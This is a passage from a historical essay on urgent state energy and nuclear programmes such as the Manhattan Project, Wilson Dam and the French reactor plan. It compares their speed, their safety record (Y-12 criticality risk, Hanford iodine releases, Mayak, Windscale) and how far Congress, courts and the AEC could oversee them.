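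| Wilson Dam, 1918–25 | Power for nitrates | US Army, then nobody until the TVA | Proven | Little | About 7 years | Missed the war, useful from the 1930s |
| French nuclear plan, from 1974 | Less imported oil | State-owned utility | Proven and repeated | Yes, oil-fired stations | About 5½ years | Met its goal, with surplus capacity |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980–86 | Less imported oil | Private fuel companies' customers | Largely unproven at full size | None for synthetic fuel | Never reached its targets | Closed after oil prices fell |

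### What separated fast from slow

Money and urgency do not explain the differences in speed. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had more money than it could sensibly spend, and both plants that came too late for the First World War began as emergency measures.

The kind of construction explains much more. The TVA needed five months to extend a line to Y-12. Niagara's extension took 19 months and used an existing canal. A new coal station took two to three years, and a new canal, dam or reactor took four or more. The TVA's wartime dams are the most striking exceptions. It built Douglas Dam in just over a year, but it had been building dams continuously since the 1930s and had just finished a similar one at Cherokee. Ontario and the Army engineers at Muscle Shoals, by contrast, were attempting something larger than they had built before.

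Douglas Dam, Kingston's first four units and the early French reactors suggest that copying a design saves time, even though the first copy may be slow. A state that wants speed should perhaps worry less about when the first plant is finished and more about whether the tenth will use the same design. But the state then commits early to both a design and a forecast of demand, and France's forecast was wrong.

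Spare capacity also let consumers start before the new supply was ready. Oak Ridge began on the TVA's existing dams and Portsmouth on the Ohio valley's existing power stations, and France ran its oil-fired plants until its reactors were ready. The munitions works of 1917 had nothing comparable, so they got no extra power when a new plant was late.

Whether a late programme counted as a failure depended mostly on whether its buyer still needed the output. The Army stopped needing nitrates in November 1918, and Congress soon stopped paying for Wilson Dam. The AEC still wanted uranium after the Korean War, and the president approved another unit for Kingston on the day of the armistice in July 1953, although Kingston's engineers were no more competent than Wilson Dam's. Électricité de France also still needed to replace oil.

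Proven technology does not look essential, because K-25 worked without it. But the Army was building plants for three enrichment methods, had a plutonium programme as well, and was willing to waste a great deal of money. A buyer with only one unproven method and a fixed date is in a much weaker position, roughly that of Union Oil's shale plant.

### Why famous successes mislead

People are more likely to remember programmes that worked. Suppose governments start 100 urgent energy programmes and 30 succeed. If later writers remember nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, they will know of 27 successes and 7 failures, and the success rate will seem to be about 79 per cent instead of 30. These numbers are invented, but the same bias arises whenever success makes a programme more famous. The nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, for example, are little known outside Alabama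 and the history of the TVA.

Studying only successes also makes it hard to learn what caused them. The Manhattan Project had a forceful general, presidential backing, a top priority rating and a frightening enemy. Testing whether these produced the bomb requires looking at programmes that had most of the same conditions and failed. Wartime backing was not enough at Queenston or Muscle Shoals.

Luck with timing also affects whether a programme seems to have moved fast enough, though this is easy to miss in hindsight. American officials started the bomb programme largely because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the United States had tested a weapon. If Japan had surrendered in June, Oak Ridge, with the same engineering, would have been like Wilson Dam, an enormous plant that came too late for its war and found another use afterwards.

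The six cases in the table are not a random sample either, so they can't give a reliable success rate. But they include programmes that fell short, so we can compare programmes by what their planners knew at the start instead of by their outcomes. On that basis, the wartime project looks much less reassuring. In the spring of 1943, the officials in charge of K-25 had money, urgency and a plant under way, but no working barrier to put in it. Their situation was closer to that of the shale companies in 1980 than to that of the engineers who began Portsmouth in 1952.

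## What did the speed do to safety?

By the Army's figures, working on the Manhattan Project was safer than comparable work in private industry. Accidents killed 62 people at Oak Ridge and Hanford from 1943 to 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and the Army estimated that 94 more would have died at national average rates. This is a surprisingly good record for a programme that put up buildings before deciding what would go inside them. But accident counts leave out hazards specific to atomic work, such as accidental chain reactions and the iodine that drifted over neighbouring farms.

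Haste could do harm in three ways. Under schedule pressure, managers shorten or skip a step they know protects people, such as a trial run or a waiting period. Secrecy keeps the people who handle a hazard or live beside it from learning about it. An operator that judges its own risks can accept a danger that an outsider would have refused. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. For example, a longer schedule does not protect a chemist who has never been told about the danger.

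### Injuries at work

The Manhattan District (1945) reported that its injury rates averaged 62 per cent below those of private industry over 547.9 million hours of work between January 1943 and June 1945. It counted injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker or prevented a return to work the next day. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison. In 1944 the project's builders had 6.5 such injuries per million hours, against 10.5 on the Army's other new construction and 27.7 among private builders who reported to the Department of Labor. The rate in the project's operating plants was 8.1, which was less than half the figure for all manufacturing (18.4) but only about a fifth below the chemical industry's (10.2), and higher than the Army's Ordnance Department's (6.5).

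The safety programme behind these figures required every main contractor with 1,000 or more workers to employ a full-time safety engineer, and a board investigated each fatal accident. At Y-12, the latest separator tanks had five guards against electrocution. One was a switch whose key came out only when the current was off, and workers needed that key to open the tank. The whole programme cost about $2.8 million, or a dollar per employee per month.

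Some precautions also saved time. At K-25, men vacuuming dust from overhead beams at first worked without safety lines. When the contractor gave them belts and lines, they worked so much faster that the contractor could halve the crew. Haste created hazards, such as crews working on four levels of a building at once, but supervisors could often deal with these by closing floor openings and scheduling dangerous jobs for when nobody was underneath.

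Outsiders could not easily check the safety record because the Army usually refused entry to state labour inspectors and insurance companies and used its own engineers instead. But one piece of evidence from outside the safety office suggests that claims really were low. Contractors paid only half the standard rate for workers' compensation insurance and still received sizeable refunds.

The figures also leave out Los Alamos, which had about 5 per cent of the project's direct employees at the end of 1944. *How to die at Los Alamos* (Wellerstein, 2015) lists 24 fatal accidents there up to September 1946. Twelve came before July 1945, and eight of those seem to have happened on duty. At the other sites' rate, there would have been about three. These are small numbers, but they suggest that leaving out Los Alamos made the average death rate look lower than it was. Most of the deaths there came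 from ordinary accidents, such as a ditch collapsing on a labourer, a truck overturning, and a steel pile falling on its driver.

Construction remained the main cause of death in the American programme for decades. *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience*, a review covering 1943 to 1975, counts 321 deaths, 184 of them in construction.

Accident counts also miss diseases that appear years later. The project had a medical section that studied radiation, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014) describes. But in 2000 Congress set up a compensation scheme for weapons workers made ill by radiation, beryllium and other toxic materials, and it has since paid out more than $20 billion. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) was still examining how complete the wartime exposure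 records were.

### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

Secrecy came close to causing a disaster at Oak Ridge. A uranium-235 atom releases two or three neutrons when it splits, and a chain reaction sustains itself if, on average, one of them splits another atom. Hydrogen in water slows these neutrons, which makes them several hundred times more likely to split uranium-235. As a result, less than a kilogram of uranium-235 dissolved in water can sustain a chain reaction, while a bare sphere of bomb-grade metal has to weigh about 50 kg. The burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

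The chemists who purified the uranium knew none of this, and their employers forbade them even to name the metal. William Wilcox, a young chemist at Y-12, had to call it "Tuballoy" or risk imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

The Army had considered the danger of an accidental chain reaction at the Oak Ridge plant and dismissed it. According to *Los Alamos From Below*, by Richard Feynman, who was a junior physicist at Los Alamos during the war, officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The physicists at Los Alamos all knew this.

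Two visitors from Los Alamos gave different accounts of how the discovery began. Emilio Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, recalls that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, sent him and the chemist Richard Dodson to look for places where uranium might accumulate. In Feynman's version, Segrè went to correct Oak Ridge's measurements of uranium-235, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution, and when he asked, they said they would handle the purified material the same way. Both men wrote decades later, and Feynman was entertaining an audience. But they agree that parts of the plant were dangerous and that compartmentalization, telling workers only what their own task required, had hidden the hazard.

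Feynman then calculated how much material workers could safely keep together, and found the plant more dangerous than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Engineers could fix this simply, by spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

The Army wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the reasons. He answered that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand". On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then formed groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers designed the next plant so that a single stuck valve would not cause uranium to build up. Feynman found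 a flaw in that design when he pointed at a symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck.

Feynman was probably right to insist that workers be taught the physics. A rule about the distance between boxes applies only to boxes, but a worker who understands neutrons can also see the danger of a bucket, a drain or a flooded floor. At Oak Ridge, at least the designers of the K-25 plant seem to have recognized the risk of a chain reaction early and allowed for it.

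Accidents still happened after the hazard was known. In June 1958, workers at Y-12 drained a liquid they thought was water into a drum, but it contained enriched uranium. Eight men were exposed to radiation and all survived, though five received doses of about 3 to 4.6 sieverts. A sievert measures radiation by its likely harm, and a sudden dose of 4 or 5 sieverts kills about half the people who get no treatment.

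### The explosion in Philadelphia

The S-50 plant at Oak Ridge is a better example of schedule pressure. General Groves asked for it in 90 days and, when the contractor called that impossible, cut the deadline to 80. According to Y-12's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age, part 2* (2014), the builders took 76. That figure can only refer to the first working sections, since the plant was still unfinished the following winter.

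The process used steam to heat pipes that held liquid uranium hexafluoride under pressure. The Navy was still developing it at a pilot plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard, and the Army needed trained men for Oak Ridge. In late August 1944 an officer asked ten enlisted men to volunteer for a dangerous job with an untried process. He told them little else, and all ten agreed (Y-12, 2013).

On 2 September two chemical engineers, Peter Bragg of the Navy and Douglas Meigs of the contractor H. K. Ferguson, were trying to unclog the pipes when the system burst, killing them both. Arnold Kramish, one of the ten soldiers, had been there less than a week. He was hurt so badly that bystanders sent for a priest, but he recovered. A cloud of the uranium compound spread over much of the yard and reached the battleship *Wisconsin*, 200 yards away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's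 *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr*. The compound reacts with moisture to form hydrogen fluoride, which burns the skin and lungs.

The explosion came less than two months after the builders broke ground on the full-sized plant. With more time, the designers could have learned from the blocked pipe before anyone built that plant, and recruits would probably not have been standing beside the pipes in their first week. A pipe could still have blocked in an unhurried pilot plant, but pilot plants exist partly to reveal such faults. Secrecy made less difference than at Y-12, because the volunteers at least knew the work was dangerous.

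### Cooling time at Hanford

The effect of schedule pressure at Hanford can be calculated. Uranium fuel from a reactor contains iodine-131, which escapes as a gas when acid dissolves the fuel. The iodine settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid of anyone who drinks the milk, with the greatest risk to small children. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so the simplest protection is to let the fuel sit before dissolving it.

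The Manhattan District (1946) records that Hanford lengthened the wait before dissolving fuel from 35 to 60 days in 1945. The additional 25 days are about three half-lives of the radioactive iodine in the fuel, so a batch would hold only about a ninth as much iodine when workers dissolved it. The longer wait also delayed the plutonium by 25 days. During the race for the bomb, the Army had preferred to get the plutonium sooner, even though the fuel held more iodine.

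Hanford released about 730,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1957, roughly three-quarters of it in 1945, according to a federally funded reconstruction in the 1990s. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) Infants near the site who drank milk from a family cow received the highest doses. A typical estimate for them is about 2 grays (joules of absorbed radiation per kilogram of tissue) to the thyroid, a very large dose for a child.

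Yet the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, which examined 3,440 people who had been children in the area, reported in 2002 that those with higher estimated doses did not have more thyroid disease. The dose estimates are uncertain enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against the more alarming claims about Hanford. Secrecy mattered here too, because the government didn't tell families about the iodine for four decades, and families who knew could have stopped drinking the milk for a few weeks.

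### DuPont's spare tubes

Hanford also supplies the best evidence that a hurried project can still include a margin for error. The Chicago physicists who conceived its reactors wanted about 1,500 tubes of uranium running through a block of graphite. DuPont, the chemical company that did the detailed design and built the reactors, added tubes in the corners of the block, for a total of 2,004. Some of the physicists thought DuPont was too cautious and feared that its methods would delay the project.

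The first reactor, B, started up in late September 1944. Within a day it lost power and shut itself down. It recovered some hours later, then failed again. In a 1965 interview, Norman Hilberry, a Chicago physicist who was there, recalled the rush to find out why. The timing of the recovery pointed to xenon-135, a gas that forms as the products of fission decay. It absorbs slow neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium-235, and half of it decays in about nine hours. Xenon built up in the running reactor until it stopped the chain reaction, then decayed until the reaction could start again.

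More uranium would overcome the xenon, and DuPont had left room for it. Operators loaded the extra tubes, and the reactor reached its rated power in 1945. If DuPont had built each reactor with only 1,500 tubes, the Army would have had to enlarge or rebuild three reactors and would not have had the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb that August.

Xenon threatened the schedule more than anyone's life, so the tubes were not strictly a safety device. But DuPont added them as a margin against unknown problems, and safety engineering depends on such margins. DuPont was in a strong position to insist on them because the government needed its engineers and paid for every tube. A private investor might have refused to spend a third more on tubes that the physicists considered unnecessary.

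### Balancing safety with production after the war

By 1946 neutrons were making the graphite in the reactors swell, which bent the tubes and tilted the shields. All three reactors would wear out together if they kept running, so the Army put the B reactor on standby that spring, giving up its production to keep it in reserve.

The Atomic Energy Commission restarted Hanford's B Reactor in 1948 and later raised its power. By the early 1960s General Electric, which had replaced DuPont, was running the wartime reactors at about 2,000 MW of heat each, eight times their original rating of 250 MW. Higher power produced more plutonium but also more fuel failures. Water from the Columbia cooled the fuel directly and then returned to the river, carrying radioactivity that peaked around 1960. None of the reactors had a modern containment building to hold in a large release. The commission's safety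 advisers worried about this, but the commission relied mainly on the site's remoteness.

Injury rates moved in the opposite direction. Physics Today's *AEC's safety record* reports that General Electric's production staff had one injury in 5.33 million hours in 1951, or about 0.2 per million hours, compared with 5.82 in the chemical industry the year before. An operator can be excellent at preventing falls and burns while taking larger risks with the river.

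### Two deaths from one plutonium core

Los Alamos kept very little secret from its own scientists. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports that the organizers considered free communication inside the laboratory indispensable and preferred it to the Army's usual practice of dividing up information. The laboratory's physicists knew more about chain reactions than anyone else, yet two of them died in accidents with the same piece of plutonium.

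On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around the core to reflect neutrons back into it, which brought it closer to a chain reaction. He dropped one, received a dose of about 5 sieverts, and died on 15 September. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold half of a beryllium shell slightly open above the core when the screwdriver slipped. He received about 21 sieverts and died nine days later.

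Schedule pressure does not explain these deaths well. Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident, though the laboratory had scarcely slowed down, and Slotin died in peacetime while showing colleagues a familiar experiment. The men at risk understood the danger and had grown used to it, and nobody outside the group had the authority to stop them. Wellerstein notes that the laboratory suspended such experiments until it had new safety rules, and that scientists then ran them by remote control. *Criticality Accidents*, a later American tally, counts 25 unplanned chain reactions, 14 of them during experiments. Daghlian and Slotin were the only people killed in those 14.

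### The Green Run

The clearest case of an operator judging its own risks took place at Hanford on the night of 2 December 1949. The US Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. To imitate a plant rushing production, Hanford dissolved "green" uranium, which had cooled for only about 16 days, and the staff bypassed the equipment that normally removed iodine.

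About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Officials went ahead even though the weather was poor for dispersing it. The cloud spread over an area of roughly 200 by 40 miles, and nobody warned the people who lived there. They learned about it in 1986, after the Energy Department released 19,000 pages of old records under public pressure.

The Green Run released only about one per cent of the iodine that Hanford emitted over the years, so it probably did much less harm than routine production in 1945. The decision to go ahead with it is more troubling. No bomb depended on the release, and waiting for better weather would have delayed it by a few days. The people who weighed the benefit to the Air Force against the risk to farm families all worked for the government or its contractor, and the families had no say.

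### Mayak

The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, Mayak, in the southern Urals under intense pressure to match the American bomb. In the plant's early years, many workers received around 1 sievert of radiation a year, about 50 times the average annual dose that international guidelines now allow.

From 1949 to 1956 Mayak discharged some 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste, containing about 2.75 million curies, into the small Techa River. Most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951. Villagers downstream drank the water and grazed their animals on the banks. About 7,500 people eventually had to leave their homes, and the authorities did not tell them why. American and Russian researchers who followed nearly 30,000 riverside residents estimated in 2005 that radiation had caused about 2.5 per cent of their solid cancer deaths and 63 per cent of their leukaemia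 deaths.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of more concentrated waste exploded after its cooling failed and its contents dried out and heated up. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. The wind carried a tenth of that, contaminating more than 15,000 square kilometres where about 270,000 people lived. Soviet officials evacuated roughly 10,000 of them, most only after months, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

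### Windscale

Less than two weeks later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Neutrons store energy in a reactor's graphite by knocking atoms out of place, and operators had to heat the reactor periodically to release it. On 8 October 1957 they heated it a second time, too soon and too fast. Their instruments, which engineers had placed for normal running, did not show the hottest spots. On 10 October the staff found fuel burning. They put the fire out with water the next day, unsure whether the water would cause an explosion.

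Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could take effect, and the reactor was producing tritium and other bomb materials as well as plutonium. To make tritium, the plant loaded the reactor with lithium cartridges in thinner casings than before, which left less margin against overheating.

The fire released at least 20,000 curies of iodine-131, and some later estimates are more than twice that. Nobody had set an emergency limit for iodine, so scientists had to work one out within days before officials stopped the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths run from about 30 to more than 100. The toll would have been higher without the filters at the top of the chimneys, which stopped much of the radioactive dust, though a good deal of the iodine got through. Sir John Cockcroft, the physicist who headed Britain's atomic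 research, had insisted on the filters when the chimneys were already being built, and sceptics called them "Cockcroft's Folly".

Sir William Penney, who ran the inquiry, also led the bomb programme that the reactor served. His report was nonetheless frank about poor instruments, missing instructions and confused responsibilities. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary that November, partly because he feared the details would damage his efforts to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. The full report came out in 1988.

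### State control, urgency or secrecy?

Most of these cases combine state control, urgency and secrecy, so a single accident cannot show which factor caused it. The useful comparisons are those in which one factor changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed much the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford fuel before and after the longer wait of 1945 | Urgency | State control, secrecy | About a ninth of the iodine in each batch |
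| Y-12 before and after Feynman's briefing | Secrecy towards staff | State control, urgency | Staff could find and remove hazards |
| Army and private construction, 1944 | State control | Wartime demand | Fewer injuries on the Army's project |
| Hanford and Mayak waste | The operator and its standards | State control, urgency, secrecy | Tanks at Hanford, a river at Mayak |

Urgency clearly did harm at Hanford, though engineers could often offset it by spending money, as DuPont did on its tubes and the Army did on its safety engineers. Money could not replace a waiting period, because iodine decays at a fixed rate.

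Secrecy harmed safety by excluding the people most likely to object. The Army corrected its mistake at Y-12 in five minutes, without noticeably slowing the project, once a physicist had the standing to demand it. Nobody had the standing to make such a demand for the people who lived near Hanford.

State control by itself appears to have contributed least to the safety problems. The Army's injury rates were lower than private builders' rates, and private plants had accidental chain reactions too. In July 1964 a worker at a privately owned uranium plant in Rhode Island mistook a concentrated solution for a weaker one and poured it into a tank, setting off a chain reaction that killed him two days later. The plant was not racing anyone. But state ownership let officials keep the Green Run secret for decades and withhold Penney's report, which would have been harder for a private company.

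The difference between Hanford and Mayak is the hardest to explain by urgency, state ownership or secrecy, because both plants had all three. Hanford put its most radioactive waste into underground tanks from the start, though dozens of them later leaked, while Mayak dumped such waste into the river. Shortages of money and materials explain some of this, since the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a ruinous war. The rest seems to come from what each operator was prepared to do to people who could not object. DuPont, which ran Hanford, brought engineers with a reputation to protect and the standing to refuse an order, while Mayak's managers answered to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief.

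## Who could check these programmes?

Several bodies had the legal power to question the Manhattan Project. The War Production Board controlled its supplies, Congress approved its funding, and federal courts decided what it owed for land. During the war, officials limited what these bodies could learn, so most of them could examine the project's costs and methods without knowing its purpose.

### One officer's signature

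The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed justification before anyone used an AAA rating. For the Manhattan Project, that would have meant telling the board's staff what the equipment was for. According to the Manhattan District's history of its priorities, the board agreed that one person, the District's liaison officer in Washington, could authorize the ratings, an arrangement no other agency had. Lieutenant Colonel A. C. Johnson held that post from August 1942 to March 1946. He had to report each AAA rating to the board and to the Army's supply command within 24 hours, and he was in constant contact with the officials who handled ratings at both.

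The reports gave the board a record of how heavily the District was using the top rating, and the board could have complained or withdrawn the privilege if the total had jumped. One named officer also had to answer for every certificate. But the board gave up the power to refuse a rating before a factory rearranged its work, and it could no longer judge whether the need was real. Johnson took his orders on policy from Groves, so he had the same goal as the people whose requests he was screening.

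The reports do not seem to have circulated widely within the board either, since the division that supervised Thordarson had not heard of the AAA orders there.

### What Congress knew

At first the Manhattan Project spent money that Congress had given the Army Corps of Engineers for other work, but by 1944 it needed more. The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, describes how $800 million went into that year's military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. Stimson and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, briefed the House leaders and brought General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to impress them. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the Senate meeting and told not to let his staff know where he was going. Edmondson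 read the floor debates and found nobody who had questioned the item.

Appropriations committees still had to approve further money, and their members learned a little more. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) describes a closed session that February with the House subcommittee on deficiencies, which handled extra funding. He told members that the project was the most secret in the war effort, that the president had ordered it, and that it had already spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

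Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. He often visited military sites to look for waste, and Edmondson found that he paid for the trips himself. Patterson had talked him out of visiting the project in 1944. In February 1945 Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more, and on the 24th Patterson and Groves went to see him in a colleague's office. Patterson told the congressmen that he did not know what the project was himself. If that was true, he could not have judged whether it was worth the money he was asking for.

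Engel was in a strong position because the House was due to debate the funding that Wednesday. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives to see the main sites. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a few colleagues. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson advises caution about Groves's stories, and she found no record of what Engel thought.

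Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending was the strongest investigator in Congress. It could issue subpoenas, and a former staff member recalled in the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview* that it often summoned cabinet secretaries to testify, to their surprise. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was assembling the Hanford site. Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry Truman*. Patterson recalled that the committee also once decided to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused. Truman learned about the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

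The project was kept secret from Congress because a careless remark could have told Germany that the United States was building a bomb. But the 1944 briefings are evidence that a few legislators could keep the secret, although one of them apparently told a reporter, whom the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, persuaded not to print it. The administration had chosen those legislators to get the money passed, and nobody expected them to examine the project. A similar group with Truman's staff and subpoenas could have looked at contracts, safety and costs without telling the rest of Congress. Meanwhile, the secret was already leaking from Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information about the bomb to a Soviet courier in the same month that Engel was asking what the roads had cost.

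### Families on the land at Oak Ridge

People whose farms the Army took had one advantage over Congress. The Constitution entitled them to fair payment, and a court would decide the amount. The Manhattan District's history of the Oak Ridge land purchase (1947) records that government lawyers filed for 56,200 acres on 6 October 1942 and the court granted possession from the next day. Owners could stay until the Army needed exclusive use of their land, and either side could take a dispute to the judge. The Army asked the first families to leave by 15 November, less than six weeks after the order, and others by dates up to mid-February 1943. It let some stay longer because they had no money to move, and it never asked the court to evict anyone.

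To take title, the government deposited its estimate of a property's value with the court. The owner could withdraw 85 to 90 per cent at once and still argue for more. But by 15 February 1943, around the last of the original deadlines, the government had filed for only 382 tracts, about half the number it would reach by mid-May. Many owners therefore had a date to leave before they could withdraw any money.

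Negotiators had no authority to bargain, so an owner could either accept the appraised price or contest it. A panel of five local people, called a jury of view, raised one award from $8,572 to $12,250 and another from $7,037 to $7,250. Trial juries then awarded the same two owners $16,000 and $20,082, respectively. The Army stopped using the panel after five cases because it expected owners to appeal every time.

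Those two awards were extreme. Local appraisers who reviewed the valuations for the Justice Department raised them by about 15 per cent, and final payments were about 11.5 per cent higher still, for a total increase of roughly 28 per cent. This suggests that the first appraisals were too low on average, though not by half, as some owners claimed.

Some families did much worse than average. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Curtis Allen Hendrix received $850 for 60 acres, or about $14 an acre, when farmland across the country averaged $34. His neighbours are a fairer comparison. Owners who had settled by the end of May 1943 received $804,062 for 21,742 acres, or $37 an acre. Hendrix got less than 40 per cent of that rate, though his land may have been poorer.

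Congress also heard the owners' complaints. Three members of the House Military Affairs Committee held hearings in Clinton and Kingston on 11 and 12 August 1943. They heard that appraisers had skipped visits, that families had sold livestock and goods at a loss on short notice, and that negotiators had used fraud to get signatures. In December the subcommittee's chairman released ten recommendations, including a review of payments to people whom negotiators had persuaded to accept too little. The Army said this review was impracticable because some owners would falsely claim coercion. It admitted to one case of misrepresentation, in which it had dismissed the negotiator and let the owner go to trial, where the jury raised his payment from $7,600 to $9,500.

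During the war, Congress could publicly investigate how the Army bought the land at Oak Ridge, without learning what the Army was building there.

### Hanford and the president's question

The Army had more time at Hanford because it did not expect to start large-scale construction before the summer of 1943. It tried to buy land directly before going to court, and it brought in federal prisoners to save crops. Even so, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Acquisition*, tight security led to rumours of waste, favouritism and collusion between the Army and DuPont. Residents complained to Congress while the administration was worried about food shortages.

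On 17 June 1943 Roosevelt asked at a cabinet meeting whether the plant might move elsewhere. Groves told Stimson that afternoon that Hanford was the only place in the country "where the work could be done so well", and Stimson telephoned the president to reassure him. Stimson made his call to Truman the same day. Roosevelt and Truman both dropped their questions because they relied on assurances from the War Department, which was running the project, and the assurance Stimson gave Roosevelt came from Groves himself.

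The landowners' court cases were more persistent. Groves (1944) reported in *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington* that about 1,200 tracts had gone to court by March 1944, most of them the previous summer. Owners of 110 tracts had received final payment and owners of 226 had received partial payment, so nearly three-quarters had received nothing. Residents had left the central part of the site by mid-July 1943.

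Groves wanted the cases settled quickly to preserve secrecy. He asked for more judges and government lawyers. He also asked the Justice Department to keep jurors from visiting the land they were valuing, which would have left them to rely on what the two sides told them. Juries were already awarding far more than the government's appraisals, and sometimes more than the owner had asked for. At the end of 1946, 236 cases were still open. The whole purchase cost little more than the original estimate of about $5.15 million, given in *Basic Data on Land Acquisition, Hanford Engineer Works*, a 1943 Army summary.

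### The fight over civilian control

Open debate about the atomic programme began after Japan's surrender. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to hold the top posts in a new atomic agency and set heavy penalties for disclosing information. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), chaired by Brien McMahon of Connecticut, began hearings on 27 November. McMahon's rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

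The act put five civilian commissioners in charge of the AEC and gave the government a monopoly on the materials that fuel bombs and reactors. Nine outside scientists advised the commission, and a Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces. Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". The joint committee's members could write legislation and demand documents, far more than Engel could do.

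POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 2* nevertheless calls the result an unaccountable structure with little outside oversight, and some of its details support that view. The AEC's staff usually suggested members for its scientific advisory committee. When the commission asked the Army for a complete inventory of what it was taking over, the Army refused. The AEC started with 37 installations and about 38,000 contractor employees, nearly ten for every government civil servant, so it depended heavily on contractors to learn what was happening in its plants.

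The Joint Committee was stronger than POWER acknowledges, but it did much of its work behind closed doors, and its members gained influence as the programme grew. In the summer of 1949 it investigated charges by Senator Bourke Hickenlooper that the AEC was badly mismanaged. Because the committee was looking for waste and disloyalty, it was not well placed to protect farm families from the iodine that Hanford released that December in the Green Run.

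Outsiders had even less information. Hewlett and Duncan, whom the commission employed to write its history, had access to all its files but had to leave out the figures readers would need to judge the debates over how many weapons to build. They published in 1972, some 20 years after the events.

### Dixon–Yates

The AEC's electricity contracts were more open than its weapons work, and one of them shows what public argument could uncover. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration did not want to pay for another TVA steam plant, so it told the AEC to sign a contract with two private utility executives, Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates. Their companies would build a plant at West Memphis, Arkansas, and supply the TVA with 600 MW to replace power it was sending to the AEC's uranium works. Three of the five commissioners objected, but the White House insisted, and the AEC signed that November.

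The Budget Bureau had taken advice on the scheme from Adolphe Wenzell, a vice-president of the First Boston Corporation, while his bank was advising Dixon and Yates on how to finance the plant. The administration left Wenzell out of the chronology of the negotiations it published in August 1954. Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, a supporter of public power, revealed Wenzell's role in February 1955, and a Senate subcommittee under Estes Kefauver questioned the officials that summer.

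Eisenhower cancelled the contract in July, after Memphis said it would build its own plant. The commission later refused to pay the companies' costs, citing the conflict of interest. In 1961 the Supreme Court agreed that the government owed them nothing, which cost the companies about $1.9 million.

The official account omitted Wenzell, so openness alone did not expose him. The TVA's allies in Congress also had a strong motive to search, because they wanted the contract to fail. Democrats had won control of both chambers in the 1954 elections, and they could read the contract, question witnesses under oath and publish what they found. Nobody outside the War Department could do that with a wartime contract. The TVA went on supplying the uranium plants, so they lost no electricity because of the affair.

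### Promoter and regulator

Wenzell had two employers with different interests. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a similar conflict within the AEC. It let private companies own reactors and required the commission both to encourage nuclear power and to license it for safety.

The conflict surfaced almost at once. In 1956 a company wanted to build the experimental Fermi reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little evidence to be sure it could run safely there. The commission withheld the report and approved construction that August. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisers a permanent legal basis and requiring the commission to publish their reports on reactor licences. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but without a serious release of radioactivity.

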